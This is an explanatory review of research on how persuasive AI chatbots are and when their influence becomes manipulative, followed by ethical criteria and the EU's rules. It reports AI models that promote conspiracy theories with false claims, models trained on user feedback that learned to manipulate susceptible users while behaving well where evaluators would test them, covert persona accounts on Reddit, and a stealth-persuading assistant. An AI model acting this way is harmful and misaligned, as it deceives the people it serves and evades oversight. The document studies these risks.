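In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with people who had proven skill at persuasion. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

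| Human persuaders | Who they were | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
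| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row uses only the AI results from the coached debaters' own experiment. The other rows use the AI average across all three.)

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect above the AI average.

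The AI models' faster and longer replies seem to explain most of their lead. The models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' pace and length, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI model increased it by 21.3 pence. People may behave differently when more than a pound is at stake.

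Most of the change in attitudes did not last. Five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis of 121 experiments in which AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour. But that analysis includes one-way formats such as AI newscasts, and conversation can be more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a chat was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

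### Voters and candidates

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change how voters felt about real candidates. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that more than 2,300 Americans rated Donald Trump and Kamala Harris out of 100 in late summer 2024, then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported one of them. Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him, and Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards her. These shifts were weaker but still visible a month later. The chatbots seldom changed how anyone planned to vote, since people can warm to a rival candidate and still prefer their own.

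The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland before the countries' 2025 elections. The chatbots moved opponents of a candidate by about ten points. According to Science News, this suggests that persuasive chatbots could tip elections where voters are undecided.

According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Concealment was therefore not necessary for these effects.

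### Facts as the main lever

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports what made chatbots persuasive in about 91,000 conversations with British adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best and moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Reframing the issue in moral terms and "deep canvassing", which draws out the other person's experiences, both did worse than the simple instruction.

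Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, which fits the weak results for tailored campaign messages.

Special training helped more than personalisation. The researchers trained a second model to predict how far each reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift it most. This runs the optimisation loop for an attitude objective inside a single conversation. The method raised the persuasiveness of openly available models by 2.3 points and made a small one about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model.

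### What happens to accuracy

Fact-checking software, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. Several changes that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing replies by predicted opinion change (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
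| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to use made-up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The most effective strategy, telling the model to use facts, also made its claims less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The last row of the table suggests that falsehoods did not cause the extra persuasion. David Rand, who worked on both this research and the *Nature* study, told Science News that a chatbot asked for enough facts will "run out of good ones". If so, inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, chatbots made 22 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims, compared with about one in an average condition.

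Listeners can't be relied on to notice false claims. In the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a partner's claims that were false and participants' sense that the partner had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

Talking to a chatbot about politics does not make people less accurate in general. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search (2025)* reports that AI conversations increased belief in true information and reduced belief in misinformation as much as searching the web did. The risk to accuracy comes from pushing a system to persuade, and it may differ between political sides. In the *Nature* study, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate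 claims, and two commentators quoted by Nature Asia note that this happened even when the chatbots were told to be truthful.

### Arguing for a conspiracy

All these studies include positions that an honest advocate could defend. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied conspiracy theories, which are harder to defend honestly. They asked 3,996 Americans to name one they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

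| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

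Arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage on average, but it was more likely to produce big changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing against a theory also had a much larger effect than arguing for it on what people were willing to post about it on social media.

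A fourth recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. The standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's usual safeguards, had complied as readily as the version without them. Developers can evidently build models that resist this use, but not all developers had done so.

The truth constraint in the "told to be accurate" row cut the effect of arguing for conspiracies by more than half and left the effect of arguing against them roughly unchanged. In about 15% of the conversations meant to promote a theory, the model did not really argue for it, and often argued against it once it began listing accurate facts. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was between seven and eight points, or 64% of the standard model's, so refusals account for only part of the reduction.

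That remaining effect is the constraint's weakness. A chatbot barred from inventing evidence can still mislead people in ways that checking each claim separately would miss. It can emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them, much like the health messages that give accurate figures but create false impressions.

A simple instruction to be truthful worked for Costello and colleagues, but the models in the studies by Wei and colleagues and by El and Zou misled audiences despite being told not to. Those models had been trained on a reward for persuading, while Costello and colleagues changed only the instructions. An instruction to be truthful may therefore work on an ordinary chatbot but fail on one trained to persuade.

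Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, a second conversation rebutted the false claims, and average belief fell to almost six points below where it had started. However, the correction came immediately and reached every participant who had heard the false claims, neither of which would be true in a real campaign.

### Do manipulative tactics work better?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of harm that the studies above mostly combine. *Process harm* is the wrong done by how someone influences a person. *Outcome harm* is the damage that follows from what the person then believes or does. The Google DeepMind researchers tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

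Participants considered a public policy or a choice between two investment funds or two food supplements. One group talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second talked to a model with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation. The third read cards that favoured one side.

To measure process, another language model checked each reply in the policy conversations for eight cues:

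- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

To measure outcomes, the researchers recorded whether people strengthened or reversed their initial view, and whether they would act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. (The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained this afterwards.)

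Instructions to manipulate raised the share of replies with at least one cue from 8.8% to 30.3%. They did not reliably raise success.

| Topic | AI compared with cards | Instructed to manipulate compared with not |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More effective on three of four measures | No significant difference |
| Finance | More effective on three of four measures | More people strengthened their initial view, but no other significant difference |
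| Health | Mixed; without manipulative instructions, the AI strengthened fewer views than the cards did | More people reversed their view |

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while maligning others and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations. A model might, for example, appeal to fear when a person is already resisting. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

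Removing these cues would reduce process harm but might not make the system less persuasive. The list also omits the one-sided use of true facts, which worked for Costello and colleagues. The outcome measures count any change in the assigned direction, whether it left the person worse off or better informed.

An AI system may also concentrate its manipulation on a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn positive ratings from simulated users, with no reward for changing attitudes. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with almost everyone else. An evaluator who tested a random sample of users could easily have missed the problem, because here too an average can hide who was misled.

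### Influence without a visible persuader

An AI system can also influence people while helping them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Unlike a debater, such an assistant doesn't have to present users with an argument to examine, because they appear to be making the argument themselves.

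In 2025 it emerged that University of Zurich researchers had been running undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Linch (2026) writes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. Their personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

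The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash. Linch considers it unethical but argues that the deception makes it more realistic, since people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. But the study's audience was unusual, because forum members had already agreed to consider opposing arguments. The study also cannot show how much of the success came from the invented identities.

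Labelling messages as AI-written would have exposed those identities, but it might not make honest-looking arguments much less persuasive. The evidence conflicts: Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labels did not reduce persuasion, while the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models (2024)* cites a study showing that labels can reduce it, although the messages remained persuasive. The voters in the *Nature* study changed their views despite knowing what the chatbot was for. A label probably matters most to people who already have reason to be wary. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade.

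### From the laboratory to ordinary use

The experiments with debaters and voters paid people to have a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and had American voters use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three versions for another eight weeks:

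- an ordinary assistant
- an assistant that quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening
- an ordinary assistant, followed by one openly persuasive conversation at the end

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
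| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 (percentage points) | 1 (not significant) | 21 |
| Typical length of the persuasive text | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The tenfold gap has two causes. The assistant argued its assigned side with only about half the people in the stealth group, which roughly halves the average effect. A passing remark in a conversation about household budgets is also much weaker than a sustained argument. Even among the people with whom the assistant argued its side, the estimated shift was only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

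People in the stealth group also noticed the covert campaign to some extent. Compared with ordinary users, they rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they measure persuasion only among people guaranteed to be exposed to it. A chatbot that shifted its users' attitudes by ten points would raise the population average by only 0.1 points if one person in a hundred talked to it. In late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting. A company could make its chatbot bring up politics more often, but that would make the persuasion easier for users and outside auditors to detect.

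Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful but modest saving. Linch also gives more weight to the scarcity of visible real-world effects than to the laboratory results.

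The stealth and open persuasion effects are not fully comparable, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the effects of many stealth messages had days or weeks to fade. Among people who had an opening to discuss basic income in the last 24 hours before the survey, the stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations. This post hoc analysis doesn't establish a cause, but it suggests that timing explains some of the gap.

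The researchers also deliberately restrained the stealth assistant by limiting it to natural openings and not training it to persuade. A determined company could do more, though Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. Even a one-point shift could decide a close election, but the estimate (which ranges from −1.6 to 3.7 points) is too imprecise to show that stealth persuasion would cause a shift that large.

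Laboratory results are a better guide when people come to a system to discuss the topic on which it has an attitude objective. Someone who asks a health ministry's chatbot about a vaccine is already giving it the attention that Simon considers scarce. The chatbot would not need to hide its subject and could make its case at length.

An optimiser might also learn to create opportunities to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered a mention of basic income, so the researchers added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page. They made these changes by hand, for every group. Three weeks later, the share had reached 60%. A system rewarded for shifting its users' attitudes would have a reason to find similar changes itself, and an audit of its arguments alone could miss them.

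## Which criteria separate acceptable from manipulative influence?

An auditor needs a list of things to check when assessing whether a system manipulates its users. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation that could supply this list, but Barnhill works around the lack of a definition by looking at the particular features people object to. Several professions already have checklists of this kind.

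### Published tests

*The TARES Test* (Baker and Martinson, 2001) proposed five principles for advertisers and public-relations staff: truthfulness of the message, authenticity of the persuader, respect for the audience, equity of the appeal and social responsibility. *Nudge FORGOOD* (Lades and Delaney, 2020) suggests seven considerations for nudges: fairness, openness, respect, goals, opinions, options and delegation. The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Ethical Behavioural Science in Public Policy* (2022) gives officials a 13-item checklist. Oxman and colleagues have nine principles for health authorities, and Britain's Government Communication Service sets standards for official press officers and campaigns.

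Seven criteria emerge from these tests and from comparing the four practices:

1. **Accuracy of the whole picture.** Do people end up with a roughly correct view, including the drawbacks? Baker and Martinson call for "substantial completeness", which means giving as much information as a reasonable person would need.
2. **Openness about aim and sponsor.** Do people know who is trying to influence them, and in which direction? The OECD asks officials whether they would be comfortable with the public observing every step. Thaler and Sunstein's publicity condition makes a similar demand.
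3. **How settled the matter is.** How strong is the evidence, and do people disagree about values? Oxman and colleagues consider the strength of the evidence, while British government rules deal with public controversy.
4. **Authorisation and accountability.** Who gave the influencer permission, and who answers for mistakes? Lades and Delaney ask whether policy-makers have both the right and the ability to nudge.
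5. **Ease of resisting or leaving.** Can people notice the influence, think it over and walk away? This combines Saghai's conditions with Thaler and Sunstein's requirement that opting out should be easy.
6. **Rivals' ability to answer.** Can opponents see the message and reply to the same people? Baker and Martinson ask whether the public can hear competing ideas. The further claim that a rival's reply can make up for a one-sided message is an inference from political campaigning.
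7. **Informed refusal as an acceptable result.** Does the influencer accept that someone may understand the evidence and still say no? This criterion is also an inference. None of the published tests lists it separately, although Baker and Martinson want audiences to be able to make a rational decision to accept or reject a message.

The choice of these seven, and the conclusions below about how they fit together, are inferences too.

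This section omits some criteria from the published lists. Baker and Martinson want persuaders to believe in what they promote, but this is hard to apply to software, and sincere people can spread false rumours. Several of the tests include fairness, but it works better as an instruction to apply every other criterion to each group separately, because an average can hide the fact that some people were misled. Barnhill's definition of manipulation refers to the target's self-interest, but when the target is a whole population, what is in people's interest is often what is in dispute.

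### How the four practices compare

The table describes each practice as it usually works, so individual campaigns may do better or worse.

| Criterion | Public-health messaging | Nudging | Political campaigning | Engagement-driven recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the whole picture | Readers expect it, but many messages leave out the size of a benefit or harm | Matters for information and framing, less for defaults | Each side gives its own half | The ranking follows predicted reactions, whether or not posts are accurate |
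| Openness about aim and sponsor | Sponsor usually clear; persuasive aim sometimes disguised | Governments can announce a nudge, but people may not notice it | Good for labelled advertisements; hidden sponsors fail | The company is known, but has no attitude aim to disclose |
| How settled the matter is | Ranges from measles vaccination to finely balanced screening decisions | Depends on whether people share the goal | Usually contested | Makes no difference to the ranking |
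| Authorisation and accountability | Ministers answer to parliament | The same for governments; weaker for companies | Voters decide at the election | Managers decide, under some regulation |
| Ease of resisting or leaving | Easy to ignore, but hard to spot what is missing | Opting out is easy; noticing the nudge may not be | Easy for most voters | Users can switch feeds, but may keep following the accounts the algorithm led them to |
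| Rivals' ability to answer | Often no rival of equal standing | Rare | Good for public messages, poor for private ones | Rivals can post, but the same system ranks their replies |
| Informed refusal | Acceptable if the aim is to inform, a failure if the aim is uptake | Permitted, but lowers the enrolment rate | A lost vote | Leaving is a loss; an angry reply is a success |

None of the practices reliably meets all seven criteria. If every criterion were necessary, ordinary campaign advertisements would be unacceptable because they are one-sided, and so would handwashing advice, because nobody argues the other side. Some criteria must therefore matter only in certain circumstances.

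### Can a one-sided message be acceptable?

Literal truth is too weak a standard. Baker and Martinson describe advertisements for Profile, an American bread, which implied that it would help people lose weight because it had fewer calories. It had fewer calories per slice only because the slices were thinner. Ounce for ounce, it had the same number as other bread. The Federal Trade Commission ordered the company to correct the false impression.

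Requiring each message to be complete seems too strong, though. An advertisement for a tax cut that doesn't mention hospital budgets is incomplete, but voters can hear about the hospitals from the tax cut's opponents. The criterion should apply to everything people are likely to hear about the issue, which may include opponents' replies.

This is a much better excuse for omissions than for falsehoods. If the advertisement leaves out hospitals, the opponent only has to mention them, but if it invents a figure for hospital spending, the opponent has to reach the same voters and persuade them that the figure is wrong before making their own case.

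The Government Communication Service tells press officers to make "as positive a case as the facts warrant", which is a useful standard for one-sided communication. Press officers may argue for a minister's policy but may not oversell it or present old achievements as new.

### Is openness enough?

A campaign may be manipulative even if it is open about its aim, method and sponsor. For example, a ministry could announce that it will use frightening advertisements about a virus to keep people at home, and put its logo on each one. The advertisements may still lead a healthy 20-year-old to greatly overestimate their own risk. Brown observes that campaigns that openly shame drink-drivers may also be manipulative.

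Frightening people is not always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking aren't obviously manipulative, even if they tell smokers nothing new. The fear should be in proportion to the danger, and a campaign can cause too much fear even if it is openly announced.

A company that runs a recommender may have no attitude aim to disclose. It can truthfully announce that it ranks posts by predicted clicks and replies, and its users would still not know whether the feed was making them more conservative or more hostile. Lades and Delaney ask policy-makers to disclose the expected effects of a policy as well as the policy itself, and the same rule would suit recommenders. But a company could comply by never studying its recommender's effects, so the rule also needs to require companies to study them.

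Lades and Delaney point out that many people who design nudges are satisfied to know what works without knowing why. Similarly, an operator whose AI system finds messages by trial and error can't explain every tactic, but it can publish the objective, the winning messages and their measured effects so that outsiders can try to explain why the messages work.

### What if settled science changes?

A matter can be unsettled because the evidence is weak or because people disagree about values, and the two cases call for different treatment. Britain's rules on political advertising, as the Government Communication Service summarises them, prohibit information campaigns from selling a government policy or influencing opinion on a matter of public controversy. This is sensible for a tax, but it could let opponents of a vaccine block a campaign for it by objecting loudly enough to make it controversial,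 however good the evidence was. The opposite mistake is to treat agreement on the facts as agreement on the policy. Even if economists all accepted an estimate of how much a tax would raise, voters could still reasonably disagree about whether to introduce it.

Even well-established conclusions are sometimes revised, as happened when rare blood clots emerged after two of the COVID-19 vaccines. If "settled" meant "certain never to change", no scientific question would qualify. A more practical test is how confident the influencer is entitled to be and whether the message allows for correction. Oxman and colleagues want authorities to explain as clearly as possible what would lead them to change their message, such as a particular infection rate.

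The Government Communication Service's guide to crisis communication illustrates this with two messages about a flood. The first says that some households have no power and that nobody can yet say how long this will last. The improved message says that at least 1,000 households are affected, that the power cut will probably last more than 24 hours and possibly up to five days, and that an update will follow at 8 pm. This gives people more to act on. Because the message includes a range and a time for the next update, a later change need not look like a broken promise.

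### Permission, pressure and refusal

A charity doesn't need parliament's permission to campaign against smoking. Authorisation matters more when a campaign uses public money, official authority or a way of reaching people that nobody else has. But authorisation can't make a message accurate, as the CDC's page on vaccines and autism shows.

Every campaign must have someone accountable for it who can answer complaints, correct errors and stop it. The OECD recommends providing feedback channels that the public can easily use and publishing results even when an intervention did not work. An AI system cannot take responsibility in this way, so its operator has to name a person or body that will.

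Ease of resisting is harder to define, because a good argument can be very hard to resist. Someone who learns that a mushroom is deadly will probably stop wanting to eat it, but nobody has manipulated them. People still need to be able to check what they hear, object to it and stop listening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who keeps offering rational arguments after the listener has made clear that they are unwelcome. This doesn't seem to be manipulation, but it would still be objectionable in a chatbot.

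Rivals matter most when a message leaves something out, but they can't supply what's missing if they never see the message. A chatbot's operator would therefore have to publish its conversations or let outsiders examine a sample. Baker and Martinson also worry that a few well-financed voices may dominate a debate, so that hardly anyone hears the other side even if it is free to answer.

Some informed refusals harm other people. A driver may know the statistics on drink-driving and drive home drunk anyway, and no road-safety campaign should count this as a success. But the state can ban drink-driving through a law that people can read, debate and challenge, so it does not have to distort their beliefs. Treating an informed refusal as a failure is much harder to justify when the decision mainly affects the person making it, as with breast cancer screening.

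Accepting refusal also guards against overconfidence. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller have called a number of sales practices manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Skwire suggests that they did so because they considered the resulting purchases irrational. An official who can't imagine a sensible person declining a vaccine could make the same mistake and assume that everyone who declines must have been misled.

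### How the criteria fit together

Four requirements appear to be necessary for acceptable influence:

- The message contains no false claims and does not create a false impression that others have little chance to correct.
- The influencer is open about the aim, the sponsor and any known effects on attitudes.
- An identifiable person or organisation is accountable.
- People can realistically resist the influence or leave.

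Doing well on one of these criteria does not make up for failing another. For example, a campaign with perfectly accurate advertisements still has to reveal who is paying for them.

Other criteria can substitute for one another. A message can present both sides, or only one if rivals are able to present the other. Where permission is needed, it may come from the public through a parliament or from each user individually, for example when someone switches on a calmer feed.

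The burden of justification depends on how settled the matter is and whether the operator accepts informed refusal, but neither criterion alone decides whether influence is acceptable. A political party treats every informed refusal as a lost vote, and few people object, so accepting refusal can't be necessary for all persuasion. But an operator that treats informed refusal as a failure needs a stronger reason, such as preventing serious harm to others. It also needs closer supervision, because its system can get better results when people misunderstand.

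These rules give plausible results for the philosophers' examples. James fails on openness because he hides his hope of inheriting Jacques's money. The teenager who keeps nagging for a phone is open about it but makes it hard for the parent to keep saying no. A surgeon who gives both the survival and mortality figures and is willing to accept a refusal passes. One who gives only the survival figure to get a signature may leave the patient with a false impression that nobody else will correct.

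### Five briefs for an AI system

The criteria are easier to judge when applied to particular instructions. Suppose that an operator gives an AI system one of five briefs.

*Raise correct knowledge of vaccine side effects.* This is the easiest of the five to defend, because someone who understands the risks and declines the vaccine still counts as a success. But if the survey covers only side effects, the system might teach people a lot about blood clots and nothing about the disease, leaving them with accurate beliefs but a distorted overall picture. The survey should also cover benefits, and its scoring should treat both exaggerated fears and complacency as errors.

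Whether an AI system may try to raise willingness to vaccinate depends partly on the vaccine. Refusing a measles vaccine can endanger others because measles spreads from person to person, whereas tetanus does not, so refusing that vaccine mainly endangers the person who refuses. The Government Communication Service recognises a government's right to encourage behaviour in the public interest and accepts that some of these campaigns need to be persuasive. However, Oxman and colleagues would consider it manipulative to withhold information about a well-documented, serious side effect, even if the vaccine's benefits far outweighed its harms. Rewarding a system for raising willingness creates an incentive to withhold such information. A health authority could defend this objective only if the system told people about the important drawbacks and somebody separately checked what they had understood.

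Whether an AI system may try to raise support for a tax depends on who is asking. A political party may use one for this if it labels its messages and makes them public, so that opponents can answer. A ministry using public money should explain what the tax is, who would pay it and when, and leave the campaigning to the parties. The Government Communication Service says that sending people unsolicited material about a policy that still needs parliament's approval is unlikely to be proper. A general-purpose chatbot that favoured the tax without saying so would fail the openness criterion, because its users would probably expect a balanced answer.

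A brief to reduce hostility between parties is, like the calmer feed, most defensible when users choose it for themselves. It is also easier to defend when the system corrects a false belief that makes people hostile, such as an overestimate of how many of the other party's supporters favour violence. A governing party would be a poor sponsor because it would benefit if people became less hostile towards it.

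One possible objective is to raise trust in the company running the system. According to the Government Communication Service, whether people see an organisation as trustworthy depends on its competence, integrity and benevolence. A company can improve all three by behaving better, but good publicity could also raise measured trust, as in the earlier case of the ministry. A labelled advertisement is usually acceptable because readers know what it is, and journalists and competitors can respond. But when people rely on the system for information, possibly including information about the company's failures, an answer designed to increase trust would look like ordinary help, and nobody else would be there to respond. The company could instead aim for users to have accurate beliefs about its record, as long as outsiders determined what that record was.

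### Can good outcomes justify manipulation?

Manipulation is probably justified sometimes. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is may be doing the right thing. Baker and Martinson also allow exceptions to their principles, but only when breaking one is necessary to honour another. The four requirements should be read similarly, as rules that an influencer needs a very good reason to break.

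The interrogator has such an excuse if no honest method would work in time. The danger is immediate, the person being manipulated is responsible for it, and the manipulation ends once the bomb is found. An AI system that promotes an attitude for months among millions of people is in a very different situation.

The AI system's operator would also have to show that manipulation works better than honesty. In experiments by Kerr and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues, one-sided texts and manipulative instructions had an advantage only in some cases.

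Even when manipulation works, the operator has to consider the risk of discovery. Suppose a ministry gains 10,000 vaccinations by hiding a side effect, but would lose 60,000 later ones if the public found out. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the expected loss is 12,000 vaccinations, so the deception does more harm than good. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is only 6,000, and the deception appears worthwhile. A ministry that wants the campaign to go ahead is likely to prefer the lower estimate, and it can't ask the public to check its figures without revealing the side effect.

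### Can any list capture manipulation?

Cohen thinks that manipulation has no strict definition, and Felicia Ackerman made a similar argument in 1995. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ackerman connects manipulation with features such as deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, but holds that none of them is necessary or sufficient. If this is right, any list of criteria will misclassify some cases. The beggar in the chocolate shop tells no lies, asks openly and may well accept a refusal, yet many people would call him manipulative.

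But the criteria can be useful without defining manipulation. "Dangerous driving" has no sharp boundary either, and a speed limit still helps, even though it stops some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones. Sunstein similarly argues that an approximate definition is good enough for the law if it picks out the kinds of manipulation that governments should regulate.

A list of criteria may also be too easy to pass in practice. In *Assessing the TARES as an Ethical Model for Antismoking Ads*, Lee and Cheng applied Baker and Martinson's five principles to 826 television ads from a CDC collection and found that the ads generally scored highly. The ads may have been ethical, or the people scoring them may have been more lenient because they supported the cause. Scoring ads for a less popular cause in the same way would help show which explanation is right.

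## Which attitude objectives should AI systems be forbidden?

An operator who badly wants a result may interpret conditions loosely, so it might be safer to forbid some attitude objectives outright. The European Union's AI Act already bans some manipulation by AI systems, but the ban depends on how a system influences people and how much harm follows, regardless of the objective the operator gave it.

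### What the AI Act prohibits

According to the European Commission's 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, Article 5(1)(a) of the Act applies only when four conditions are all met. The first is that somebody markets, supplies or uses an AI system, and the others concern technique, distortion and harm.

The ban applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Commission interprets these terms broadly. "Subliminal" includes misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. A technique can also count if people notice it but cannot resist it, so the definition avoids the main objection to the hidden-influence view. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, for example when a system learned it from its training data or because it increased the system's reward. Incidental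 manipulation is exempt if the supplier has taken appropriate precautions.

The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Commission interprets this condition using EU consumer law. Consumer law mostly deals with purchases, which involve a definite decision, but someone who comes to think better of a minister may not have decided anything.

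Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to somebody. Freshfields, another law firm, lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so a ministry may face less risk than a company. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions.

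The Act treats systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or people's votes as high-risk, which means that operators may use them if they and the suppliers meet certain duties. These include managing risks, keeping records and arranging human oversight. Tools that only help a campaign organise itself, without exposing voters to their output, don't count. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties. The new date for these systems is 2 December 2027. (The EU's rules on political advertising apply separately.)

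### What developers prohibit

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess their most capable models for four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike Article 5 of the Act, the Code mentions beliefs as well as behaviour, and it specifically covers attempts to influence large populations. But Akbulut and colleagues observe that both the Code and the Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

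Google DeepMind's threshold works similarly. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that would require extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Because the threshold concerns a model's capabilities, it doesn't settle whether a particular customer may run a particular campaign. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues report that most risk management was still voluntary.

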